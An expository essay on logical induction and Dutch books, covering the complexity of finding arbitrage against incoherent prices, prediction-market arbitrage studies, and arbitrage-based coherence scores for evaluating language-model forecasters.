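Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit of a logical inductor gives positive probability to every list of further axioms that a program can generate, as long as the list is consistent with the theory. The complaint that the fair-coin prices rule out the simple pattern "all heads" therefore doesn't apply to this limit. The trader can get rich only in worlds where the tosses follow a sequence that no program can produce, and it seems unreasonable to fault a reasoner for underpricing those worlds.

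Neither of the two proposed repairs is enough alone. One counts unlimited gains only when they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. This protects the fair-coin prices from the trader who always bets on heads, but not from the trader who goes through every run. In every world, that trader holds the right run of m tosses once for every m, so its gains are unbounded. The other repair, which requires the trader's worth to tend to infinity, seems to leave fixed lists exploitable by a different trader.

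The two repairs work together, though the argument for this isn't in the original proposals. At fixed coherent prices, the probability-weighted average of a trader's net worth over all worlds is zero. If the net worth also has a lower bound, it can't tend to infinity throughout a set of worlds with positive probability, because the average would then have to rise above zero.

The combined repair has a drawback if the reasoner's own limiting prices supply the probabilities. When the price of an unsettled sentence falls to zero, the worlds where it is true have probability zero, so a trader who bought it on the way down no longer counts as exploiting the reasoner. The reasoner would then be free to become certain without proof. One researcher recalls an unpublished result that may make the choice less important. It implies that any pricing method that meets a relaxed criterion, which allows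 fixed prices, for every possible deductive process also meets the original criterion.

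## How hard it is to find a Dutch book

A reasoner violates the logical induction criterion only if an efficient trader can make unlimited profit from its prices, so the incoherence the criterion permits depends on which Dutch books are hard to find. Finding one can be hard even in a finite list of prices posted on a single day, when there are no announcements to wait for.

### The search as a linear program

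A trader facing such a list has to decide how many tickets to buy or sell on each claim. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, first list the outcomes the claims can distinguish. The trader's profit in each outcome is de Finetti's sum, b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ), where only the stakes b are unknown. The best book is the choice of stakes that makes the worst of these profits as large as possible, with the total stake again capped at one ticket.

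This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a quantity subject to limits on weighted sums of the unknowns. This program has one limit for each outcome. Andrews points out that a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of claims and outcomes.

Finding a Dutch book is hard because the number of outcomes doubles with each new claim that is logically independent of the others. Ten such claims have 1,024 outcomes, thirty have more than a billion, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Andrews and Sarkar sort a stock's daily return into four bins, which gives 256 outcomes over four days and would give more than a million over ten. Some new claims add no outcomes, such as "A or B" when A and B are already on the list, but a trader can't count on that.

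### Deciding whether prices are coherent

Small cases often have a shortcut that avoids listing the outcomes. Nils Nilsson, who posed the general problem, asked whether A can have probability 0.8 and B 0.3 while "if A then B" (meaning "not A, or B") has 0.6. This is impossible without a Dutch book, because a trader who sells one ticket on A and one on "if A then B" and buys one on B takes in 1.10 on balance and pays out at most 1.

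Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether a list of prices is coherent is, in general, NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, no polynomial-time method can decide coherence for every list of prices.

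When prices are coherent, there is a short proof that they are. If some probability distribution over worlds fits m prices, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds. Someone can therefore prove that a hundred prices are coherent by listing at most 101 worlds and their probabilities. The proof stays this short even if there are 10³⁰ possible worlds, but finding the right ones is hard.

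Deciding coherence is hard even if every claim involves at most two facts. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show this by turning a colouring puzzle into a list of prices. We can restate the puzzle as a timetabling problem. Suppose a school has to fit its exams into three slots, and no student can sit two exams at once. A reasoner gives each exam a probability of 1/3 of being in each slot. The reasoner is also certain that no exam occupies two slots and that no two exams with a student in common occupy the same slot.

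If a valid timetable exists, rotating its slots gives two more, and assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three matches all the prices. If none exists, no probability distribution matches them. Anyone who could quickly decide whether such prices are coherent could therefore quickly decide whether a valid timetable exists.

The Dutch book against these prices, which the paper doesn't work out, is to sell one ticket on every claim. This sale never loses money, and it breaks even only in worlds from which one could read off a valid timetable. If no valid timetable exists, the trader makes at least 1 in every world. The bets are therefore easy to choose, but it is hard to know whether they are sure to win.

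The trader standard depends on what a trader wins, so a trader can exploit the reasoner without solving a timetable. Suppose the reasoner priced a new set of exams in this way every day. A trader who sold one ticket on everything each day would exploit the reasoner if the exams failed to fit on infinitely many days, because a seller can't lose at a price of 1. If the reasoner priced its certainties slightly below 1, the same sale could lose money whenever the exams fitted, and the trader would need some way to tell which sets were impossible.

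More generally, the hard part of finding a Dutch book is checking a candidate set of bets. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a fast method for finding the worst outcome for a given set of bets would yield a fast method for deciding coherence. They use this result to show that deciding coherence takes only polynomial time when every claim involves at most two facts and the claims never link the facts in a loop.

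### Matching bets on combinations of events

Economists and computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to design markets for bets on combinations of events. *Betting Boolean-Style* (Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, 2003) describes an auctioneer who receives orders for tickets on any logical formula, such as "A, and either C or not B". The auctioneer wants to accept some of the orders without risking a loss.

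If the auctioneer can fill part of an order, this problem is co-NP-complete, which means that deciding whether the answer is "no" is NP-complete. A single order shows why it is hard. Suppose someone offers 0.50 for a ticket on a long formula. The auctioneer can sell the ticket and be sure of keeping the 0.50 only if no combination of events would make the formula true. Otherwise, the auctioneer could lose 0.50. The auctioneer therefore has to work out whether the formula can be true, which is the original NP-complete problem.

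If orders are all-or-nothing, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. For an NP-complete problem, you can at least check a lucky guess, but here, as Fortnow and colleagues put it, "you can't even tell if you've been lucky". They also stress that all these results concern the worst case, and that most sets of orders may be easy. When orders are divisible and there are few events, the problem is always easy, because ten events, for example, have only 1,024 outcomes.

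A long list of outcomes doesn't by itself make the search hard. *Combinatorial Betting* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) compares two ways of betting on a race. Twenty horses can finish in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If people bet that one horse will beat another, finding bets that an auctioneer can accept without risk is NP-hard. If they bet that a horse will finish in one of several positions, such as first, second or fifth, it can be done in polynomial time, provided that the auctioneer can fill orders in part. Finding the worst outcome for a set of position bets means matching horses to positions to maximize the total payout, and fast methods for that have existed for decades.

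Setting prices can be harder than finding a Dutch book against them. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), computing prices for those same position bets is #P-hard for a market maker that uses the logarithmic scoring rule.

### Traders limited to a few propositions

One way to make the search manageable is to limit how many propositions a trader can combine. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* defines trader classes T₂, T₃ and so on. A trader in Tₖ can bet on at most k propositions, which must be connected by an inference rule from a fixed list, such as the rule linking a claim to its negation.

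Under the paper's "ladder theorem", such a trader's best guaranteed profit per unit of total stake equals the worst local violation, and it comes from the small group of propositions where that violation occurs. A group's violation is the smallest amount d such that its prices can be made consistent with each other without moving any of them by more than d. If A and not-A are each priced at 0.60, moving both prices to 0.50 is enough, so the violation and the profit are both 0.10.

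This profit never falls as k grows, since a trader who can combine three propositions can also combine two. If the rules let the trader combine all the propositions, the trader can profit from any inconsistency once k reaches their total number.

For any fixed k, a computer can find the best profit in polynomial time. A hundred propositions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the linear program for a triple has at most eight outcomes. But the work grows quickly with k, because the same hundred propositions form about 17 trillion groups of ten.

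An example with three lamps shows what a trader limited to pairs of claims can miss. The lamps are in another room, each on or off, and a reasoner gives a probability of 0.90 to each of the claims "lamps 1 and 2 differ", "lamps 2 and 3 differ" and "lamps 1 and 3 differ". Any two of these probabilities are consistent. For example, the first two claims might both be true with probability 0.80, and each might be true without the other with probability 0.10.

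As with the votes of Ann, Bob and Cal, at most two of the three pairs can differ. A trader who sells all three tickets takes in 2.70 and pays out at most 2, which guarantees a profit of 0.70, or about 0.233 per unit of stake. Lowering each price by the same amount, to 2/3, would make the prices coherent, as the theorem predicts. A trader limited to two of the claims can't guarantee a profit.

The theorem's polynomial time bound assumes that we already know which combinations of true and false are possible within each small group. These are obvious for a claim and its negation. But the auctioneer's order for a ticket on one long formula involves a single proposition, and it may be infeasible to work out whether that formula can be true. A Dutch book can therefore consist of one bet and still be very hard to find. Tₖ excludes such books because it is restricted to listed rules.

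### Large books that are easy to find

Suppose a reasoner is given a ring of 101 lamps and prices, for each neighbouring pair, the claim that one is on and the other is off. Going once round the ring leads back to the first lamp, so the number of changes between on and off must be even. At most 100 of the 101 claims can therefore be true.

The prices are coherent at 0.90 each, because they total only 90.9. At 0.999 each, they total 100.899, so a trader who sells every ticket keeps at least 0.899, or about 0.009 per unit of stake.

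The trader needs all 101 claims to make a Dutch book. If we leave out any one of them, we can make each remaining claim true or false as we please by setting the lamps one after another, so no prices for those 100 claims can be incoherent. The lamps also have 2¹⁰¹ possible settings, too many to list in a linear program. But anyone who notices the ring can find the book by adding up the prices.

A ring is harder to notice in a network of lamps where many rings overlap. *Faster exact solution of sparse MaxCut and QUBO problems* (2022) describes a polynomial-time method, due to Barahona and Mahjoub, that finds such a ring by looking for shortest paths. The method uses two copies of the network. If the claim that two lamps differ has price p, a step between those lamps has length p if it stays within one copy and length 1 − p if it crosses to the other. For each lamp, we then find the shortest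 path to its counterpart in the other copy.

Any such path crosses between the copies an odd number of times and traces a loop in the original network. If its length is less than 1, the loop gives a Dutch book. The trader sells the tickets for the crossing steps, buys the tickets for the other steps, and keeps at least 1 minus the length of the path. In the ring priced at 0.999, every step crosses and has length 0.001, so the path has length 0.101 and the trader keeps 0.899. (Polynomial time isn't always fast enough in practice. The same source reports that the literature had considered this procedure too slow to use directly in exact solvers for related problems.)

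The shortest-path method doesn't find every Dutch book about lamps. Suppose there are five lamps, and the reasoner assigns a price of 0.65 to each of the ten claims that two of them differ. No path has length below 1, so the method finds nothing. But at most six pairs can differ, which happens when two lamps are in one state and three are in the other. A trader who sells all ten tickets takes in 6.50 and keeps at least 0.50. Checking every group of five lamps as well would still miss some books. With seven lamps and every pair priced at 0.58, each group of five passes the check, but the trader can sell all 21 tickets for 12.18 and pay out at most 12.

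The number of propositions in a Dutch book is therefore a poor measure of how hard the book is to find. A reasoner that priced each of the 101 claims in the ring at 0.999 every day would fail the logical induction criterion, because a very simple program can sell it every ticket, but it would pass any test that used only traders limited to 100 propositions.

### What traders find in real markets

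Traders on prediction markets search for Dutch books with their own money. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket, a site where users trade tickets on future events, in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from the "Yes" and "No" tickets on a single question, and about $29 million from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the candidates in one election. Only about $95,000 came from separate markets with a logical link between them.

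The $95,000 covers only the links that Saguillo and colleagues could find, and traders may have profited from others. It therefore doesn't show that traders find only the books whose logic the site displays. The researchers compared markets on the same topic with the same closing date, and asked a language model which combinations of results were possible. Among 46,360 pairs of markets connected with the 2024 US election, the model classified 1,576 as dependent. A formal check reduced these to 374, and inspection by hand left 13.

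The two larger figures are probably too high as a count of Dutch books. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter rules, and their total for the same year was $291,424. They counted a profit only if the trader collected a complete set of tickets within ten minutes, or bought tickets and exchanged them through Polymarket's own conversion tool within about ten seconds. They left out the "Yes" and "No" tickets on single questions because Polymarket fills both from one shared pool of orders. In a week of data with 308 million messages, the two sides mirrored each other exactly except for 20 apparent glitches.

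A Dutch book can also persist when everyone can see it. Suppose the "Yes" tickets on all the candidates in an election cost 0.97 in total. Buying the whole set guarantees a profit of 0.03, but the buyer's money is tied up until the result. If the "No" tickets are too cheap, Polymarket's tool lets the buyer turn a complete set into cash immediately. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the "Yes" tickets were too cheap and only 36 in which the "No" tickets were. A lasting inconsistency in market prices is therefore weak evidence that the inconsistency was hard to find.

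Basketball markets show a similar pattern on a much shorter timescale. A team that wins by more than some margin has also won the game, so a ticket that pays if the team wins by more than that margin should never cost more than one that pays if it wins at all. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for violations of this rule in 173 games and found 290 episodes in which a trader could have made a sure profit, with a median length of 16 seconds. Within single markets they found only seven episodes, with a median length of 3.6 seconds, about the shortest their data could register.

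Any program can check the rule about margins instantly, so the difference is more likely due to Polymarket keeping separate order books for the winner and the margin, which someone has to link. The reward for linking them is small. In about three quarters of the 290 episodes, the average trade available at those prices was about 15 tickets.

Before anyone can check such a rule, they have to recognise that two questions are related. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) gives the example of "Which party will win the Senate?" on Kalshi and "Senate control after the 2024 election?" on Polymarket, a rival market. Both concern the same event, but neither site has a mechanism that can verify this and let traders offset one position against the other. Results about NP-completeness don't measure this difficulty, because they start from claims whose logical relations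 are already written down. Limiting a trader's computing time doesn't settle which links between plain-English questions the trader should be presumed to know, either.

Language models can now make some of these links themselves. In a case from *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 was forecasting precipitation in Dallas and detected that Kalshi's prices implied a higher probability for more than three inches than for more than two. Partly for that reason, it gave more than two inches a probability of 0.22, although the market's price was 0.98.

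## Scoring a finite set of forecasts by arbitrage

The logical induction criterion applies to a reasoner that posts prices forever, but anyone who tests an AI forecaster has only a finite list of its probabilities. The largest profit a trader can guarantee by betting against the list seems a natural measure of its incoherence, but it needs some limit, because a trader who finds a Dutch book can repeat the same bets for unlimited profit. Of the two arbitrage scores now in use, one caps the trader's stake and the other moves the prices as the trader buys and sells.

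### Guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar score a list by its guaranteed profit, which is the most a trader can be sure to win with a total stake of one ticket. Tickets bought and sold both count towards the total. The guaranteed profit is the answer to the linear program described earlier.

For the whole list, as for the small groups in the ladder theorem, guaranteed profit is also the smallest amount d such that the forecaster could make the prices coherent without moving any of them by more than d. The proof uses a game in which the trader places bets and an opponent then chooses the world that gives the trader the least profit. Letting the opponent choose a probability distribution over worlds doesn't change the result, because the trader's average profit can't be lower than the profit in the worst world. By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed profit is also the same if the opponent chooses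 the distribution first and the trader replies. The trader then does best by putting the whole stake on the claim whose price is furthest from its probability under that distribution, which earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is d.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes about 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Raising the probabilities of the narrow ranges by about 0.0111 each and lowering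 that of the wide range by the same amount would make all three consistent. Rounding to four decimal places moves a probability by at most 0.00005, so it can't by itself produce a guaranteed profit larger than that.

Adding a question to the list never lowers the guaranteed profit, since the trader can ignore the new ticket. Two forecasters can therefore be compared only on the same questions. The guaranteed profit also reflects only the worst inconsistency on the list. If a forecaster prices one claim at 0.50 and its negation at 0.60, the trader is guaranteed a profit of 0.05, and the profit is the same if the forecaster does this for a hundred unrelated claims.

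### The logarithmic arbitrage score

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats the forecaster as a market maker, a dealer who always agrees to trade but raises a ticket's price as people buy it and lowers it as they sell. The market maker's opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities, and it pays traders by the logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a trader who moves a price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.18 if the claim is true and loses 0.22 if it is false. The logarithmic arbitrage score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee against this market maker.

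For a claim and its negation there is an exact formula. Call the forecaster's prices a for A and b for not-A, and suppose the trader moves them to q and 1 − q, which add up to 1. The trader's total gain is

ln(q/a) + ln(q/(1 − b)) if A is true, and

ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − q)/b) if A is false.

A higher q increases the gain if A is true and reduces it if A is false, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the q that makes the two equal. Solving for q and substituting it back gives a score of

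−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

At prices of 0.50 and 0.60, the square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, and the score is about 0.010. At prices of 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are about 0.939 and 0.033, and the score is about 0.057. The guaranteed profit is 0.05 in both cases, because the trader stakes half a ticket on each claim and the prices add up to 1.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, each 0.10 away from 1.

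Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, prove that the largest sure profit against a market maker of this general type is also a distance from coherence. Under the logarithmic rule, that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The two scores therefore measure distance differently, and the nearest coherent prices can differ between them. For the pair at 0.89 and 0.01, the smallest equal adjustment gives 0.94 and 0.06, while the trader in the logarithmic market moves the prices to about 0.966 and 0.034.

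### Why the scores disagree, and which to use

The difference comes from the number of tickets traded, which Paleka and colleagues don't count. At 0.50 and 0.60, the trader sells about 0.20 of a ticket on each claim before the prices add up to 1 and the opportunity disappears. At 0.89 and 0.01, it buys about 1.25 tickets on each claim. The average profit per pair of tickets is close to 0.05 in both cases. But a logarithmic market maker changes its prices very little per ticket when they are near 0 or 1, so the trader can trade about six times as many tickets in the second case.

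Whether the second pair of forecasts is really worse depends on how they are used. Suppose A is "the dam holds this year". A forecaster who gives 0.89 to A and 0.01 to "the dam fails this year" implies that the chance of failure is both 11 percent and 1 percent. An insurer who relied on these forecasts could charge eleven times too much or too little. If a claim is priced at 0.50 and its negation at 0.60, the claim's two implied chances are 50 and 40 percent, a difference that would rarely matter as much. This is why the logarithmic score suits forecasts of rare events.

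The logarithmic score also suits a tester who wants to add up errors. The hundred unrelated claims priced at 0.50 and 0.60 have a total score of about 1.02, against 0.010 for one such claim. The score can also handle conditional forecasts, since the dealer can call off a bet when its condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 0.50 chance of passing and a 0.80 chance of being signed if it passes, but only a 0.30 chance of being passed and signed. The first two probabilities imply that the last should be 0.40. The logarithmic score is 0.011, the same as for a forecaster who prices a single claim at 0.40 in one wording and 0.30 in another.

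Guaranteed profit is easier to interpret because it shows how far some forecast has to move. It also stays finite, while the logarithmic score is infinite for a forecaster who gives probability 1 to both A and not-A. A tester who wants to check every consequence of coherence for a large set of events will probably prefer guaranteed profit, as Andrews and Sarkar do.

The logarithmic score also falls faster than the guaranteed profit as errors shrink. If the forecaster changes 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.50 and 0.51, the guaranteed profit falls tenfold, to 0.005, but the logarithmic score falls a hundredfold, to about 0.0001. Some tolerance for small errors is sensible because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, nobody should discard an election model for giving a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on another. They count a check as failed when the logarithmic score is at least 0.01, roughly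 the score for giving the two main American parties a combined probability of 1.10 of winning the presidency.

Their frequentist score makes this tolerance explicit. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports how often each event happened. Even with a perfect simulator, its probabilities for A and not-A would rarely add up to exactly 1 if it ran separate simulations for each. For negation, the frequentist score divides the error by the size of error that such chance variation would produce:

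|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The formula gives about 0.14 for the prices 0.50 and 0.60, and about 0.30 for 0.89 and 0.01. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99 percent confidence interval, so both pairs fail. The number 400 is a choice about how strict to make the test. Paleka and colleagues do not estimate how much a particular forecaster's answers vary, and leave that to later work.

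### Why the criterion does not carry over directly

None of these scores limits the trader's computing power. Andrews notes in a footnote that guaranteed profit and the logical induction criterion rest on the same principle, that coherence is the absence of profitable exploitation. But the linear program, like the classical test, considers every possible set of stakes.

On a short list this makes no difference. With 14 events and four outcomes, a laptop solves the linear program almost at once, so a trader in a hurry finds the same book as a trader with unlimited time. Computing limits matter when there are too many outcomes to list, or when nobody has worked out which outcomes are possible. In those cases it would be useful to apply the logical induction criterion itself, but two things go wrong. (The difficulty and the remedies below follow from the definitions. The works on AI forecasters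 don't discuss them in these terms.)

A reasoner fails the criterion only if its losses are unlimited. On a finite list of forecasts, any one trader makes finitely many trades and wins a finite amount, so every list passes, including one with a price of 0.60 for each claim and 0.60 for its negation.

Suppose we instead fail the forecaster if any efficiently computable trader is sure of any profit at all. This is equivalent to the classical test, because for every Dutch book against a finite list, some efficient trader has the necessary trades written directly into its code. Recall the reasoner who gives a probability of 0.25 to "the smaller prime factor of this number ends in 3", where nobody can factor the number. Four very short programs each buy a ticket on one of the possible last digits, 1, 3, 7 and 9. One of them buys the right ticket, and it runs instantly. Nobody knows which program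 it is, but the definition requires only that it exist.

The original criterion avoids this problem because a trader can't keep winning after its stored answers run out. A polynomial bound limits only how running time grows over successive days, and a single list of forecasts has no successive days, so the bound doesn't restrict the trader there. To excuse forecasters for failing on hard problems, a tester has to restrict the trader in some other way.

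### Fixing the trader's program in advance

A tester can require the trader's program to be finished before anyone sees the forecasts, then measure how long the program takes to find a Dutch book. Because the program must work for any prices, it can't contain one prepared for these forecasts.

This doesn't quite close the loophole, because some books depend more on facts than on prices. Someone who has seen the question about the large number could spend a year factoring it and put the answer in the program. The program should therefore be finished before anyone chooses the questions, or else the tester should count the year of factoring as part of the program's computation.

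Kroer and colleagues worked under a similar time limit when they built a market maker for bets on the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 63 games and so 2⁶³ possible outcomes. Their program first uses quick rules to remove part of the arbitrage. For example, at most one of Duke and Cornell could win five or more games, because they would have met in the fifth round if both had got that far. The program then searches for any remaining arbitrage by solving a series of integer programs (optimization problems with whole-number unknowns), which can take exponential time. The search could not finish within its 30-minute limit until 45 of the 63 games were over.

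The main drawback of using a fixed program is that the result depends on the programmer's skill. If the program finds nothing, the forecasts may be coherent or the search may be poor. The method of Kroer and colleagues helps because, while it runs, it produces both a trade with a known minimum profit and an upper limit on the profit any trader could guarantee. If the trade is sure to make 0.042 and the limit is 0.050, a better program could add at most 0.008 to the guaranteed profit. Early in a search, though, the guaranteed profit may still be zero, and then the limit is little help in judging whether any arbitrage exists.

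### Restricting the propositions

Another remedy is to restrict what the trader may bet on, regardless of its program. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* limits a trader to k propositions linked by a listed rule. Paleka and colleagues use ten fixed types of check, each involving two to four questions. Some compare a claim with its negation or a paraphrase, and others compare "A and B" or "B if A" with their component claims.

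This remedy is the easiest to apply, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same score from the same forecasts. But the number of propositions is a poor guide to difficulty, as the ring of lamps showed. Publishing the checks also lets developers see what their forecasters must satisfy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the checks on negation and paraphrase, and also the check that a forecast equals the weighted average of the forecasts given B and given not-B.

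### Requiring profit on fresh questions

The remedy closest to the original criterion is to require that the same trading rule keep making a profit on new questions. A program that always buys "this digit of pi is a 7" at 0.10 makes 0.90 on the one question it gets right, but on new digits it wins about one time in ten and breaks even on average. By contrast, a program that sells both tickets whenever the prices of a claim and its negation total more than 1 profits on every such pair it finds.

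*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related betting test that limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a coherent model. It checks whether a model's current prediction equals the average of its predictions after seeing more data. In each round, the tester simulates data from the model's own predictions, updates the model on them, and records how its prediction changes. If the changes average out to zero, nobody can expect to profit by betting on their direction. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses each bet and its size using only earlier rounds. Against a coherent model, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so a tester who gets that far can reject coherence at the 5 percent level and stop. Reason and colleagues say that failing to reject coherence within a given number of updates doesn't certify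 it.

Their bets are favourable on average but, unlike those in a Dutch book, can lose in any one round. The rule about stakes still applies, because a trader who must commit to a method before seeing the next question can't use a book made for that question.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* takes a step towards a trader that learns such a method. A small neural network divides its budget among eight candidate books, four of which are decoys whose claimed logical relation is false. One kind of decoy pairs a claim with the negation of an unrelated claim. The network receives the prices and surface features, such as the presence of a negation, but no labels showing which books are genuine. During training, the share of its budget placed on genuine books rose from about half to about 75 percent. The paper also scores forecasting models on propositions absent from their training and, in one experiment,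 on a new wording of negation.

Fresh questions take work to write, and someone has to decide which questions are of the same kind. A book that links ten questions about one election may never have a close equivalent, so this test would miss it. The trader must also not share private information with whoever writes the questions. For example, the question writer might build numbers from prime factors chosen by a rule that the trader also knows. A logical inductor would eventually learn that rule, but a forecaster has no chance to learn it during a short test.

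### Profit as a function of computing time

The three remedies work better together. The following procedure is a new proposal, and none of the works above carries it out.

1. Choose a way of generating sets of questions, and use some practice sets to develop a trading program. Decide which logical rules the program may assume, and then stop changing it.
2. Generate fresh sets of questions and collect the forecasts, asking each question separately.
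3. Run the program on each set, and record the best guaranteed profit it has found after one second, one minute, one hour and so on. Count a profit only once the program has verified the worst outcome, and include the time spent on verification and on working out how the questions are related.
4. Average the results over the fresh sets at each time limit, and report the whole curve with its sampling error.

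Two familiar cases show what the curve measures. The guaranteed profit against a forecaster who prices both A and not-A at 0.60 is 0.10 at practically every time limit. If a forecaster instead gives 0.10 to each possible value of a remote digit of pi, the guaranteed profit is zero until the program has had time to compute the digit, then rises to 0.90.

In this example with invented numbers, two forecasters answer the same 200 fresh sets of 40 questions, and the table shows the average guaranteed profit.

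| Trader's computing time per set | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| 1 minute | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| 1 hour | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| 1 day | 0.042 | 0.060 |

Y looks worse than X after a day's search, but a program finds nearly all of X's inconsistencies in a second and needs more than a minute to find most of Y's. If each forecaster used about a minute of comparable computing time per set, it seems fair to judge them by the row for one minute or a little more, where X does ten times worse. The theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues somewhat support this choice, because their agents need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they must take seriously. A bank planning to trade at these prices against well-equipped rivals would care more about the last row.

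The procedure is more lenient than the criterion in one respect, because the program must verify its profit. In the timetable example, a trader could sell a ticket on every claim without risk, but couldn't tell whether the sale was sure to win. Those winnings would count under the criterion once the deductive process had ruled out a valid timetable, but they count under this procedure only if the program can rule one out in time.

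A program that sees the prices can profit from random variation in the answers, even on fresh questions, so this variation needs separate treatment. A tester can ask each question several times and average the answers before running the program. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the guaranteed profit against averaged forecasts is never higher than the average of the guaranteed profits against the individual sets of forecasts.

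Existing tests supply many of the proposal's parts. Andrews and Sarkar fix their events in advance and solve the linear program completely, which gives the right-hand end of the curve for sets small enough to search in full. Paleka and colleagues generate questions automatically and use a language model to reject sets whose questions don't have the intended logical relation. The proposal adds a penalty for the trader's computing time and a rule that nobody may change the trader's program once the fresh questions exist.

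Andrews suggests having a second model propose new test problems based on earlier results, and Paleka and colleagues leave a similar idea to future work. Such a model could find weaknesses that a fixed list of checks would miss. But adding a question never lowers the guaranteed profit, so a model that can keep adding questions to a set can raise the score but never lower it. Its search for good questions is part of the trader's work, so the tester should count that time against the trader too and measure the profit on new sets built by the same method.

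## What arbitrage tests have found in AI forecasters

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models about a stock's return on the next trading day. The test covered 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. The models received the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as "below −1" or "between −1 and 1". They asked each question in a separate session, so a model could not take its other answers into account.

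### How large the inconsistencies are

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit of stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other models included Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Guaranteed profit also measures how far at least one of a model's 14 probabilities would have to move for the set to become coherent. On average, this was about 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 and about a fifth of a point for GPT-OSS-120B.

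Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had the best result, was exploitable by more than rounding can explain. A trader who could bet on any combination of the 14 events could make at least 0.001 from it on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

Staying coherent about stock returns is probably easy, since a model can count how many of the 60 returns fell in each range and answer every question from the counts. Forecasting public events requires more judgement, and the inconsistencies look much larger. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote questions related to these: negations, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and chains of events in which each implies the next. A language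 model then checked the logical links, and the researchers reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no mistakes.

When GPT-5.1 gave probabilities for a claim and its negation, the average squared error in their sum was 0.047, the same as if every sum had missed 1 by 0.22. A constant error of that size would guarantee a trader a profit of 0.11 per unit of stake. For sets of three or more alternatives, the average squared error was 0.224, equivalent to a constant error of 0.47. Very different patterns of error can produce the same average, and a forecaster whose sums were exact in 19 cases out of 20 and off by 1 in the other would score about the same on negation.

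Older models failed often in an earlier benchmark. Paleka and colleagues ran their ten checks on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, then built 500 sets of related questions for each check. On the platform questions, o1-mini failed the negation check 58 percent of the time and the paraphrase check 56 percent of the time. Its average logarithmic arbitrage score for negation was 0.07, about what a forecaster would get for assigning a probability of 0.50 to a claim and 0.75 to its negation.

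### Coherence and accuracy

Among the 15 models in the stock-return test, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and the Brier score (the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) was 0.91. Guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 across the models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The sample was large enough to tell which model was more coherent in 101 of the 105 pairs, but which was more accurate in only 32.

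The training data for several of the models may have included some of these returns. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which would inflate the correlation. But the Brier scores suggest that memorization had little effect, because a model that had memorized every return would score close to zero.

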